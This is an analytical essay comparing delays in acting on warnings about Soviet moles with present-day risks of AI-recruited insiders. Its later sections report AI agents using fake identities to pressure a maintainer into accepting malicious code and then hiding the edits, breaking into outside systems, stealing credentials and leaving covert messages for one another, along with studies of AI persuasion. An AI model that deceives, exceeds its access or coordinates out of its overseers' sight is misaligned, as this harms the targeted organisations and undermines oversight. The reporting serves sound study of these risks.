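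Jasper Harker, the acting head of MI5, dismissed Jane Archer, who had questioned Krivitsky so skilfully, after she criticised him for incompetence at a meeting of senior staff in November 1940. Liddell wrote that the situation would not have arisen without Harker's incompetence, though he thought she had gone too far. Her career is often told as another story of penetration, but there is no sign that a Soviet agent had anything to do with her dismissal. Anthony Blunt, another of the Cambridge moles, gave her report on Krivitsky to the Russians from inside MI5 two months after her dismissal, but by then MI5 had already neglected Krivitsky's lead for nearly a year.

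SIS took Archer on and put her to work on Irish politics. In 1944 Vivian suggested that she join Philby's new section. Philby recalled in his memoir, *My Silent War*, that the proposal was a nasty shock. He could think of no good reason to refuse, and he knew that Krivitsky had told her about the journalist in Spain. He gave her intercepted radio messages from Eastern Europe to analyse, which kept her busy and away from his past. When Gouzenko defected the next year, Philby recommended that MI5 send Roger Hollis to Canada instead of Archer, although he knew she would do it better.

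Jane Archer returned to MI5 in 1945 or 1946. After Maclean and Burgess fled in 1951, she and Arthur Martin compiled a summary of Philby's career and noticed that he fitted Krivitsky's description of the journalist. Philby had kept her off the subject for a year or two, much less time than Harker's temper and MI5's reorganisation had.

### Why moles cannot explain the American delay of 1939 to 1942

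For eighteen months after the dinner, no investigator had Chambers's names. Berle had them, and Roosevelt may have had them too. Neither was a Soviet agent, and Berle gave an ordinary explanation for his silence. Philby could not have interfered, since he was a newspaper correspondent in September 1939 and had no post in Washington until ten years later.

The FBI was responsible for the delay from March 1941, and Ladd's 1948 review attributes it to a note that was filed away, a slow background check and a failure to ask Berle one more question. A mole could have arranged all of these, but the same files show that headquarters pressed its New York office for progress every month from October to January, which someone trying to suppress the case is unlikely to have wanted.

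There is no evidence that Lauchlin Currie, who worked in the White House and was named on Berle's list, knew about the list or talked Roosevelt out of believing it. Suspicion might still fall on him because he could have influenced Roosevelt if Berle did take the list to the President. But Berle had no intention of sending a report, so no mole was needed to stop one.

### Ranking the explanations

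One way to rank the explanations is by how much sooner a mole would have lost access to secrets without each of them. By that measure, the most important seems to be that nobody had the job of pursuing the lead. This explains most of the delay over Chambers's names, much of what happened to the Maclean lead after Archer lost her post, and the eighteen months before September 1939 when the British services had only partial information about King.

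Vagueness probably comes second, almost entirely because of the Maclean case. The gap between belief and proof is third, although it would rank first by legal outcomes. Wartime priorities and trust in colleagues follow, in no firm order. Both made it easier to leave a lead alone, but neither stopped officials who had a definite task. Penetration ranks lower in these four cases than its fame suggests. It mattered a great deal at the end, when Philby's warnings helped Bentley's contacts and Maclean escape trial, but it caused few of the earlier years of inaction. Distrust of the informants and party politics come last, because distrust delayed action on Chambers by some months at most, and politics became a factor only after most of the delay had passed.

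This ranking of eight explanations is tentative because it rests on only four cases, and several other rankings would fit the table about equally well. The cases also aren't independent. Levine delivered two of the warnings within a day of each other, the warnings about King and Maclean came from the same informant, and the FBI handled both American lists, which overlap. A historian who weighed Volkov as heavily as the other four would rank penetration much higher.

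The cases are more useful for ruling out explanations than for confirming them. King's case shows that officials can act within a day even when they distrust the informant. Chambers's first three years show that a warning can go nowhere even when no mole blocks it. Bentley's case shows that an agency can have a list of names and be willing to act on it, yet not get convictions soon.

The larger difficulty is that people remember these informants because they turned out to be largely right and because officials were slow to act in every case but King's. False accusations that officials ignored have mostly left no trace, and neither have the moles whom nobody reported. We therefore can't judge from these four cases how often waiting was the right decision. On the day in 1940 when the FBI received 2,985 complaints, most of them were presumably mistaken, malicious or trivial. Hoover may have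 picked an unusually busy day, but even at a tenth of that rate his agents would have had more than 100,000 complaints a year to sort through. A historian would need to know what happened to a representative sample of those complaints to judge whether the FBI was especially slow with Chambers or slow with everybody.

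## What did waiting cost, and what did acting on accusations cost?

Whether officials waited too long depends on how much the people they left in place went on to give away, and on how many innocent people they would have harmed by acting sooner. A quick response does not necessarily prevent much damage. The British removed John King from his desk within a day, but he had had no Soviet contact since June 1937, so his arrest may have saved very few documents, whereas Donald Maclean still had a great deal to pass on.

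### What Moscow received after the warnings

Maclean was at the Paris embassy when Jane Archer questioned Krivitsky in early 1940. He returned to London when France fell and worked there until 1944, then spent four years in Washington and about eighteen months in Cairo. He is usually said to have given Moscow 4,593 documents between 1941 and 1945, or roughly 900 a year. He passed all of them after Krivitsky had recognised the SIS paper, which makes this the best-documented loss in these cases.

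The figure probably overstates what a successful search in 1940 would have saved. Guy Burgess, John Cairncross and Anthony Blunt supplied another 12,208 documents in the same years, so Maclean accounted for a little over a quarter of the total, and some of his papers must have duplicated theirs. Moscow also distrusted its British sources. Its officers couldn't understand how a man with Philby's Communist past had got into British intelligence, and by one later estimate about half the documents went unread. The Soviet Union was also an ally for most of this period. But if catching Maclean had led MI5 to the other three, the search would have saved far more than his own share.

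The years after 1945 were probably more damaging, but the evidence is thinner. Maclean worked on Anglo-American atomic policy in Washington, and he was about to take over the American Department when the Korean War began. He presumably passed on what he could, but the count stops in 1945 and the decrypted cables don't extend it. Benson notes that almost all the traffic between Moscow and London is missing, and that the readable NKVD messages between the two cities cover a single week of September 1945. In July 1950 a drunken Maclean told the writer Goronwy Rees, "You used to be one of us, but you ratted", as quoted by Coldspur. The remark is good evidence of his loyalties, but not of what he had recently handed over.

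The only yearly figures for the Silvermaster group come from a weak source. Connell's online summary, *The Silvermaster Spy Ring*, gives the number of rolls of film the group delivered each year without citing a source. The last column divides each figure by 26 to compare it with what Bentley collected on her fortnightly trips.

| Year | Rolls of film | Average per fortnight |
|---|---|---|
| 1942 | 59 | 2 |
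| 1943 | 211 | 8 |
| 1944 | 600 | 23 |
| 1945 | 1,895 | 73 |

The early figures look plausible. The historian Kathryn Olmsted writes that Bentley usually collected at least two or three rolls and once as many as forty. Hoover told the White House that forty was the average. That would come to more than 1,000 rolls a year, well above Connell's figure for any year in which Bentley carried the film. The 1945 figure is the hardest to check because NKVD officers had taken over by then. Rolls are also a poor measure of secrets lost. Moscow complained that about half the documents the group photographed in the summer of 1944 were unreadable. Other material was certainly valuable, including a War Production Board report on the output of bombers, tanks, radar and submarines, which Silvermaster sent in June 1943.

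Almost all of this film reached Moscow before Bentley talked to the FBI, so the slow response to her can't explain its loss. The slow response to Chambers may explain some of it. He had not named Silvermaster to Berle, but he had mentioned three other members of the group, including Lauchlin Currie. In 1942 military counter-intelligence officers objected to Silvermaster as a suspected Communist, and in July the Civil Service Commission recommended barring him from government work for the rest of the war. Silvermaster appealed to the Under Secretary of War. White intervened for him, and so did Currie, whose name had been in Berle's notes for almost three years. Silvermaster kept his job and later received two promotions. White might have saved Silvermaster's job without Currie's help, but this is the clearest case in which leaving a warning unread seems to have protected someone it didn't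 name.

Very little is certain about any spying Alger Hiss did after 1939. That September, the month of the dinner at Berle's house, he became an assistant to the State Department's political adviser on the Far East. He held that job until the spring of 1944, then moved to the office that planned the United Nations. The documents Chambers hid in Brooklyn all date from before these posts. Haynes, Klehr and Vassiliev call the case against him closed in *Spies*, but the KGB files they rely on can't show how much he delivered to the GRU.

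If Hiss was ALES, Gorsky's cable of March 1945 gives some idea of what he was doing. According to the cable, ALES and his group obtained only military information, and he did not regularly supply State Department papers because the GRU had little interest in them. Benson doubts this and thinks Hiss would surely have handed over whatever he obtained. One GRU message, from September 1943, contains Hiss's real name. It begins to relay a report about someone "from the State Department by the name of HISS", but the next 121 code groups are unreadable. So there is almost no documented loss from Hiss after the warning, though the presumed loss could be large.

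### The loyalty programme

By 1947 the American government had begun to act on much weaker evidence than Bentley's. On 21 March Truman signed *Executive Order 9835* (1947), whose preamble calls for "complete and unswerving loyalty" from federal employees. The order covered every civilian employee of the executive branch. vLex's *Loyalty-Security Programs* explains that Truman hoped to prevent harsher measures from Congress.

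Each department set up a loyalty board. *Truman orders loyalty checks of federal employees* describes how the boards used FBI investigations and the Attorney General's lists of subversive organisations to review every employee. A board could dismiss someone if it found "reasonable grounds" to believe they were disloyal, and the employee could appeal to a Loyalty Review Board. In Teaching American History's *Statement by the President on the Government's Employee Loyalty Program*, Truman insisted that membership of a listed organisation was only one piece of evidence. In practice, joining a left-wing group at college in the 1930s could be enough to put someone under suspicion, according to Today in Civil Liberties History's *Guilt by Association*.

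Truman made the standard harsher in April 1951 by changing the test to "reasonable doubt" about a person's loyalty. *Executive Orders 9835 and 10450 (1947, 1953)*, an encyclopedia article, describes this as shifting the burden of proof to the employee. Two years later Eisenhower replaced Truman's order with one about security risks in general, a category that included homosexuals and people who drank too much.

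Totals for the loyalty programme vary because writers stop counting at different dates. EBSCO, a reference publisher, gives figures for March 1948. Time's *Some Were Disloyal* reports a later interim count by Attorney General Tom Clark, and Truman Library's *Truman's Loyalty Program* quotes estimates for 1947 to 1956.

| Count | Screened | Needed further investigation | Judged disloyal or dismissed | Resigned |
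|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 1948 (EBSCO) | Over 420,000 | 399 | 8 | Not given |
| Clark's interim report (Time) | About 2.1 million | 6,344 | 59 | 883 |
| 1947–56 (Truman Library) | Over 5 million | Not given | About 2,700 | About 12,000 |

The resignations are hard to interpret. By Clark's count, for every person a board judged disloyal, fifteen resigned rather than face a hearing. Some may have been guilty of something, but others presumably could not afford a lawyer or did not want to discuss their friends in front of a panel. Clark also reported forty-four cases of mistaken identity, in which an employee shared a name with a suspect. Under the later rules, even a dismissal was weak evidence of disloyalty. In the mid-1950s the Civil Service Commission reported that 8,008 "security risks" had left the government. According to Today in Civil Liberties History's *Civil Service Reports on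 Impact of Federal Loyalty Program*, 5,912 of these cases had nothing to do with loyalty.

By the end of 1952 the screening had not uncovered a single case of espionage. It may have kept a few sources out of government, and some of the people who resigned may have been sources. But the method was poorly suited to finding spies, because the boards looked for Communist associations, which Soviet officers had told their best recruits to drop. Moscow had also told Bentley's contacts to stop work more than a year before Truman signed the order.

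### Dorothy Bailey

An accused employee received written charges and could bring a lawyer and witnesses to a hearing. But the charges only had to be as specific as the department thought security allowed, and the order let the FBI withhold an informant's name even from the board. To do so, the FBI had to certify that secrecy was essential and give the board enough information about the informant to judge what he or she had reported.

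In 1948 a regional loyalty board told Dorothy Bailey, who worked for the US Employment Service, that it had information that she had been a member of the Communist Party. She denied it under oath and brought evidence of her good character. Nobody testified against her. At her appeal, her lawyer asked about the informants, and the chairman of the Loyalty Review Board replied that he did not know who they were and did not think they had made their statements under oath. The panel also asked whether she had ever written to the Red Cross about its segregation of blood donations by race.

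Bailey lost her job and sued. In 1950 a federal appeal court upheld her dismissal by two votes to one, largely because nobody has a constitutional right to a government post. The Supreme Court split four to four the next year, which left that decision in place. Her accusers may have been right, but the board had no means of finding out, because it could not tell an informant like Bentley, whose name the FBI was hiding for good reasons, from a colleague with a grudge.

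Accusers could suffer too. Rees had known since the late 1930s that Burgess worked for Moscow, but he told MI5 only after Burgess and Maclean had vanished. Coldspur describes how Guy Liddell of MI5 brought Anthony Blunt to his first meeting with Rees. At a later meeting Rees named Blunt as another conspirator, and the officers received this coldly. When Rees published what he knew in 1956, his friends accused him of disloyalty and he lost his post as head of a Welsh university college. Rees had other reasons for staying quiet, since he had been an informer for Burgess himself, but his treatment can't have encouraged anyone else to come forward.

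### How many innocent people for each mole?

Acting on weaker evidence catches moles sooner but harms more innocent people. How bad this tradeoff is depends heavily on who is under suspicion. The numbers below are invented.

Suppose informants have accused 1,050 officials, of whom 50 are moles and 1,000 are innocent. Under a low threshold, the government removes anyone who faces one believable accusation. Under a high threshold, it also requires corroboration from another source. Assume the low threshold catches 80 per cent of the moles and 20 per cent of the innocent, while the high threshold catches 30 per cent of the moles and 1 per cent of the innocent.

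- The low threshold removes 40 moles and 200 innocent people, or 5 innocent people for each mole.
- The high threshold removes 15 moles and 10 innocent people, or about 0.7 for each mole.

Lowering the threshold from high to low removes 25 more moles and 190 more innocent people. That is 7.6 innocent people for each additional mole, which is worse than the average of 5.

If the same two tests were applied to a government of two million employees, 200 of them moles, the low threshold would remove 160 moles and about 400,000 innocent people, or 2,500 for each mole. The high threshold would remove 60 moles and 20,000 innocent people, or about 333 for each mole. The tests are just as accurate, but these ratios are worse because there are about 10,000 innocent people for every mole instead of 20. The real loyalty boards dismissed a much smaller share of the people they screened, around one in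 1,850, and still seem to have found no spies.

A defector's list is a very different case. Soviet cables support the accusations against at least ten of the fourteen people named in Hoover's first letter about Bentley. If the other four were all innocent, moving all fourteen out of sensitive work would have affected 0.4 innocent people for each mole. This suggests that the American government was too cautious about acting on a short list from a well-placed informant, and later far too willing to act against everybody else. But officials could not have known that figure in 1945, and another defector's list might have been much worse.

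### Steps short of dismissal

The example treats every removal as equally harmful, but a transfer to duller work does much less damage than a dismissal for disloyalty. It also needs less evidence, and an employer can reverse it. But a transfer alerts a real mole that something is wrong, and it protects secrets only if the new job has less access to them. It is doubtful that this was so in the Foreign Office of the 1940s. Lomas and Murphy quote a report of July 1945 on the Washington embassy, where Maclean was then serving. A clerk had worked alone at night in the cipher room with the door unlocked, staff had escorted outside workmen through it against instructions, and the burglar alarm was "perpetually out of order". A diplomat whom the embassy had moved to trade statistics could probably still have seen a good deal of secret material.

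Secret monitoring harms an innocent person least, as long as it stays secret. But a mole being watched can go on passing secrets, and following people takes a lot of staff. The FBI needed about 250 agents to monitor Bentley's contacts, so it could not have done the same for every name in its files. In the spring of 1951 the British kept the most secret papers from Maclean and also had him followed in London, though not to his house in Surrey. He may well have noticed both measures.

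Investigators can also plant a document and see whether it reaches the other side, but they need a way to see what the other side receives, which MI5 did not have in 1940. The document may also need some true information to be convincing, and false information can mislead honest colleagues who read it. The FBI used this method against Judith Coplon, a Justice Department analyst whom Venona had exposed. Agents let a bait memorandum reach her and arrested her in March 1949 as she met a Soviet official of the United Nations. Two juries convicted her. Her appeals raised problems with FBI wiretaps and her arrest without a warrant, and she never served her sentence, but she did lose her access to the files.

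Finally, a government can give up punishing a spy in exchange for information. Blunt and Cairncross both confessed in 1964, and neither was prosecuted. Blunt made his admissions grudgingly, and his deal caused a scandal when it became public in 1979. Offering Chambers immunity in September 1939 would have been a better deal, because the documents he had hidden in Brooklyn were then only about eighteen months old.

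## What is an AI-recruited insider, and is there evidence of one?

King, Maclean and Bentley's sources all took instructions from human handlers, many of whom investigators eventually identified. An AI-recruited insider is a person with trusted access to an institution who, knowingly or unknowingly, acts against it at the direction of an AI system. As of late November 2026, there seems to be no publicly confirmed case in any company or government. There is evidence about some of the steps such a recruitment would need, but its quality varies greatly from step to step.

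Three kinds of people are easy to confuse here, and only the first two count:

- A willing recruit knows that an AI system is giving the instructions and agrees to follow them.
- A deceived recruit thinks the instructions come from somebody else, such as a colleague, a customer or a lover.
- A person who uses AI for wrongdoing of their own has not been recruited by it, because the plan is theirs and the AI is a tool.

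TechTarget's *How AI caught a malicious North Korean insider at Exabeam* describes someone who doesn't fit the definition, because he worked for a human government and AI at most helped him get hired. In the summer of 2025, the security company Exabeam hired a remote worker who turned out to be a North Korean operative with a stolen identity. His interviewers had suspected him of using generative AI to answer their questions.

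The line between willing and deceived recruits was already unclear in the Soviet cases. Pieck told King that a Dutch bank wanted his information, and Hoover could not say how many of Silvermaster's friends knew where their papers went. AI adds a further uncertainty, because a person may be directing the system. If an intelligence officer tells a chatbot to befriend an engineer and get certain files, the officer is the handler and the chatbot is closer to a courier. The engineer couldn't tell whether anyone was directing the chatbot, and investigators might not be able to either.

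Some security writers also use "insider risk" for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. In *AI Agents Have Become an Insider-Risk Problem*, Schuett (2026) applies the term to software that operates with legitimate credentials. In November 2026, Udinmwen reported in *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* that a coding assistant had exposed live passwords during a routine code review. Such leaks don't count here as evidence of an AI-recruited insider, because they can happen without any employee turning against the company.

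### What an AI system could offer a recruit

Most of Bentley's sources spied out of belief. The Communist Party and the politics of the 1930s had usually converted such people already, so Soviet recruiters mainly had to choose among them. An AI system has no party to win people over in advance, but it could claim to serve a cause its target already believes in. If the target thinks the AI is a conscious being in captivity, the AI could itself become the cause.

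King needed money, and criminals still recruit people like him. ITPro's *The easiest way into a company isn't always through a vulnerability anymore* summarises a study by the security firm TrendAI, which describes an underground market for insiders with brokers and referral bonuses. One buyer offered $1,000 a day for a FedEx employee who could enter tracking information. TrendAI found that workers rarely join a company intending to betray it, but that criminals can persuade them to over time. The firm sells protection against such threats, so it has some incentive to make the market look large. To compete in this market, an AI system would need its own money or control of someone else's.

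An AI system's biggest advantage is probably in deception. Pieck had to rent an office in London and keep travelling from Holland to maintain his story, while a chatbot can play a businessman or a colleague without doing either. Affection matters too, as it did for Bentley, whose loyalty to Moscow did not last long after Golos died.

### Experiments on persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the largest body of evidence. It reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a human or an AI system, typically for about 14 minutes, and then rated the proposal again. Nobody told them which they were talking to.

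The table shows how far each group moved opinion, compared with a chat about a neutral topic.

| Persuader | Number | Average shift, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 132 | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 |
| Debaters who returned after coaching | 43 | 9.7 |
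| AI systems | 6 models | About 13 |

The AI systems' lead seems to have come from how much they could write. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, whereas a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI systems to human lengths and speeds, they did no better than the coached debaters. Persuasion rose with the number of factual claims, whether or not the claims were true. People who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly any more likely to feel that their partner had made things up, which is perhaps more troubling for the risk of deceived recruits than the results in the table.

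In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with a neutral chat, while AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

This is very different from recruitment. Giving up some of a £1 bonus to help children breaks no promise and carries no risk, while an insider may lose a career or go to prison, and must keep choosing to continue for months. The persuaders were also strangers to the people they talked to. If recruiters mostly select people who are already sympathetic, as the Soviet services did, skill at changing opinions is less useful to them than it sounds.

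The effects also faded. When the researchers went back to the participants in September 2026, AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9 among those who answered again about policy, typically ten months after their conversation. The effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months. This offers limited reassurance, because a handler keeps working on a recruit after the first pitch. Hackenburg and colleagues leave to future work whether repeated conversations with an AI system would sustain the effect or build on it.

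*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) comes closer to studying a relationship. It concerns romance-baiting, a scam in which the swindler spends weeks or months winning someone's trust online before asking for money. The study compared human operators with an AI agent over seven days of conversation. Participants trusted the AI agent more, and 46 per cent did what it asked, compared with 18 per cent for the human operators. However, people who agree to a small favour in a supervised study may still refuse to harm their employer. The conversations also lasted only a week, whereas Soviet intelligence was willing to wait years for a recruit to become useful.

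### The open-source maintainer

In those studies, researchers had told the AI systems to win people over. In July 2026, an agent tried to manipulate a real person with trusted access although nobody had told it to. This happened during a cybersecurity exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the open internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

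In the most serious sequence, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. Anyone can propose a change to such a project, but a human maintainer decides whether to accept it. The agent researched the maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve its code. The maintainer refused. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

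If the maintainer had given in, they would have been a deceived insider, at least for one decision. But the agent was seeking a single approval and had no apparent plan for the maintainer afterwards, so in Soviet terms this was closer to tricking a guard into opening a door than to running a source.

AISI's set-up made the behaviour more likely. Its staff had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed, though agents also misbehaved when the instructions were sound. It is "uncertain" whether the agent understood that the maintainer was real, according to the technical report, which Willison quotes. Outsiders can't yet check much of the account because AISI declined interview requests from Scientific American, though it plans an independent review.

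An agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others working on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used them. NKVD officers took over Bentley's sources in 1944 in a somewhat similar way. The agents in July handed on only accounts and files, but an AI system that forgets everything between sessions might still be able to keep up a relationship with a human contact by leaving itself notes.

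### Agents that hire and manage people

AI agents can already find people who will work for them. In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) studied RentAHuman, a marketplace that opened in February 2026 so that agents could pay people to do physical tasks. On 20 February it had 303 public postings, with a median payment of $25 per worker. At least 99 came through channels meant for software, and some of the 303 were requests for help with fraud or impersonation.

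The postings had attracted 50,953 applications, so many people were willing to do the work. Workers could not reliably tell who was hiring them, because the site's data labelled 300 of the 303 posters as human, including all 99 that used the software channels. Some of those labels may have been correct, since a person can also use a software channel. Mehta and Deshkumar could not rule out a human behind any particular posting.

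Much of the activity was also publicity. Antena 3's *A apărut platforma unde roboții angajează oameni*, a Romanian news report, describes an AI agent that supposedly hired a man in Mexico to release a captive lobster into the sea. Human operators supervised the job, and after two days' work the man said he had not been paid. In any case, the job did not involve an employer's secrets, so it is not an example of recruiting an insider.

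Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests agents in real businesses, gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a shop to run. The Indian Express' *AI hiring humans?* reports that Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants by telephone and hired two people, and that some applicants did not realise they were talking to AI. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* adds that Luna offered some of them work after a single call of five to fifteen minutes. Fortune (2026) reports that another Andon agent found and hired a barista for a café.

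Luna had more trouble managing people than hiring them. Business Today's *AI boss fires human employee after repeated lateness* reports that one of the shop's workers was late for about 23 shifts while Luna lost track of the attendance policy it had written months earlier. Researchers had to tell it to search its memory. It then recommended dismissal, and human staff made the decision. Andon Labs had moved Luna to a newer model by then, but it still needed the reminder.

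The journalist Evan Ratliff had similar trouble at HurumoAI, a start-up he staffed almost entirely with AI agents. Rock-Torcivia (2026), in *A journalist created a startup run almost entirely by AI agents*, writes that the agents forgot the tasks they had given the one human intern. One agent fired her by voicemail and later messaged her as if she still worked there. The agents also invented facts about their own work and later recalled them as true. A Soviet source would probably have stopped meeting a handler who behaved this way.

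These two small experiments with openly employed staff suggest that, for now, keeping a recruit useful over months would be harder for an AI system than winning him over, though agents may well improve.

### Acting for an AI persona

In one case, a man allegedly did dangerous things for a chatbot without pay. In March 2026 the father of Jonathan Gavalas, a Florida man who had died by suicide, sued Google over his son's use of its Gemini chatbot. According to the lawsuit, as Fortune (2026) reports it, Gavalas spoke to Gemini as his "AI wife" and came to believe that it was conscious and trapped in a warehouse. Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* describes the family's claim that he carried out missions to "liberate" it. On 29 September 2025 he allegedly went to a storage area near Miami's airport to intercept a truck carrying a humanoid robot,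 but no truck came.

These are one side's allegations, and no court has ruled on them. Futurism, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports the chatbot at times reminded Gavalas that it was not real and tried to end the conversation. Nothing suggests he acted against an employer, or that Gemini was pursuing a plan of its own.

The case doesn't quite fit either kind of recruit because, if the lawsuit is right, Gavalas knew he was following an AI system's instructions but was badly mistaken about what it was. He would have acted out of both belief and love, which in Bentley's day usually came from a political party and another person. So an attachment to an AI persona may be strong enough to make someone take serious risks. But he seems to have been losing touch with reality, and colleagues might notice that in an employee with access to secrets.

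### What the lack of a confirmed case tells us

Perhaps no AI system has ever recruited an insider, which would fit how clumsily AI systems managed people at Andon Market and HurumoAI. But it could have happened without anyone recognising it. A recruit who didn't know that the instructions came from an AI system couldn't report it, and an employer might record the incident as ordinary fraud. Governments may also know of cases and keep them secret, as the American government kept Venona secret for decades.

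An AI system that approached a few carefully chosen people would probably be harder to detect than one that approached many, as an example with invented numbers suggests. Suppose the system approaches 1,000 employees, two agree to help, and one in twenty of the others tells a manager. That produces about fifty reports. If it instead approaches twenty carefully chosen people and one agrees, the others, reporting at the same rate, will produce about one report, which is easy to overlook. The lack of confirmed cases is therefore some evidence against large, crude campaigns, provided that somebody compares the reports, but much weaker evidence against a few patient approaches like those Soviet intelligence used to find its best sources.

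## How fast would institutions act on such a report today?

No case of an AI-recruited insider has been confirmed, so there is no record of how long an institution takes to act on a report of one. The nearest recent evidence comes from AI agents that broke into outside computers while their developers were training or testing them, and from an engineer who stole AI secrets from Google. None of these cases began with a report that an AI system had recruited somebody, but they give some idea of how long well-funded institutions now take to notice that a trusted person or system has misused its access, and to tell the people affected.

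### Recent response times

| Case | Began | Discovery | Notification | First action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent enters an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June 2026 | By 12 August | 10 September, to the agency | 15 September: the agency takes the portal offline |
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026 | By 16 July (Hugging Face); 20 July (OpenAI learns its agents did it) | 16 July, to the public | 19 July: OpenAI starts revoking credentials |
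| Anthropic models breach three organisations | From April 2026 | By 30 July | 30 July, to the public | Unclear |
| Google's Gemini breaches three companies | May 2026 | Unclear | September, to the public, after a press report | Unclear |
| Linwei Ding steals files from Google | 21 May 2022 | December 2023 | By 6 January 2024, to the FBI | 29 December 2023: Google suspends his access |

The Google breaches are the least well documented. The May date comes from a Ukrainian news report, bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, which calls them the first known case of their kind, although Anthropic's breaches apparently began in April. The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* reports that Gemini got in by guessing login details.

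The Australian case is the best documented because the government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* goes through them day by day. An agent that OpenAI had asked to research medical spending hacked into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, up to 55 days after the hack, following a review of billions of past runs. OpenAI took another 29 days to tell the agency. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the company attributed this gap to "validating and investigating the facts".

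OpenAI then emailed a public address for reporting security flaws. The message described a "security vulnerability" that a model had identified, so a break-in looked rather like a routine tip. Nobody at the agency noticed the email for almost 36 hours. Staff confirmed the flaw on 15 September, marked the incident "low" in impact and took the portal offline that evening. The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard on 19 September, nine days after the email. A ministerial adviser had suggested telling the institute "as we will get asked when they were advised".

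OpenAI was much quicker the next time. It alerted the government of New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours, according to The News International's *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks*. By then its earlier delay had become a national scandal. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian inquiry on 6 October that the company had learned "it is better to inform, even with partial information".

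In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI knew some of what its agents were doing before the attack. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) takes its dates from a talk the company gave in August. On 4 July, OpenAI's agents caused an outage in an internal system. The company revoked the credentials they had stolen, deleted messages they had left for each other and fixed the flaw they had used. Four days later, the agents found a new way to communicate. On 16 July, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and code, announced that AI agents had attacked it, and OpenAI got in touch to ask whether OpenAI was affected too. On 20 July, OpenAI learned that its own agents were responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so because the attackers had used them.

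OpenAI's technical report describes several warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The FBI was in a similar position in March 1941, when it had two leads to Chambers and did not connect them. But OpenAI made the connection within about nine days of the attack, while the FBI took months.

### Linwei Ding

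Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on software for its AI data centres. The US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) describes how he copied text from Google's files into Apple Notes on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. Between May 2022 and May 2023, he uploaded more than 500 files this way and took on roles at two Chinese start-ups without telling Google. While he was in China, another employee scanned his badge at the office entrance to make it seem he was at work.

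On 2 December 2023 Ding uploaded more files, and this time Google detected the uploads. Six days later he told an investigator that he had wanted a record of his own work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted everything. He resigned on 26 December. On 29 December Google learned that he had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as the head of one of the start-ups. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets* (2024), Google then suspended his network access, locked his laptop and found the older uploads in its records. The FBI searched his home on 6 January, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

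Google had a named suspect, Ding, on 8 December and let him keep his access for three more weeks. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, so after the interview. In TechTarget's *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets*, Google says it "quickly referred the case to law enforcement", which is fair if one counts from 29 December. Google could presumably have searched the same records on 8 December.

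The courts were much slower. A jury convicted Ding on 29 January 2026, three years and eight months after the first upload, on seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not proved Ding knew or intended that he would benefit the Chinese government, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*. The judge found "no indication at trial" that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with that government, MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) reports. On 1 September he sentenced Ding to a day less than twelve months, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. Ding is appealing.

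A case of AI recruitment could easily end the same way. A company's records might prove that an employee took the files, but not who or what had asked for them.

### Who has to report what

The new AI laws require reports from the companies that develop the most powerful models, but not from the banks, ministries and other employers that use them.

| Law | Who must report | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
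| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of frontier models (the largest and most capable) | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Large frontier developers | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
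| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days for companies that follow the EU's code of practice |

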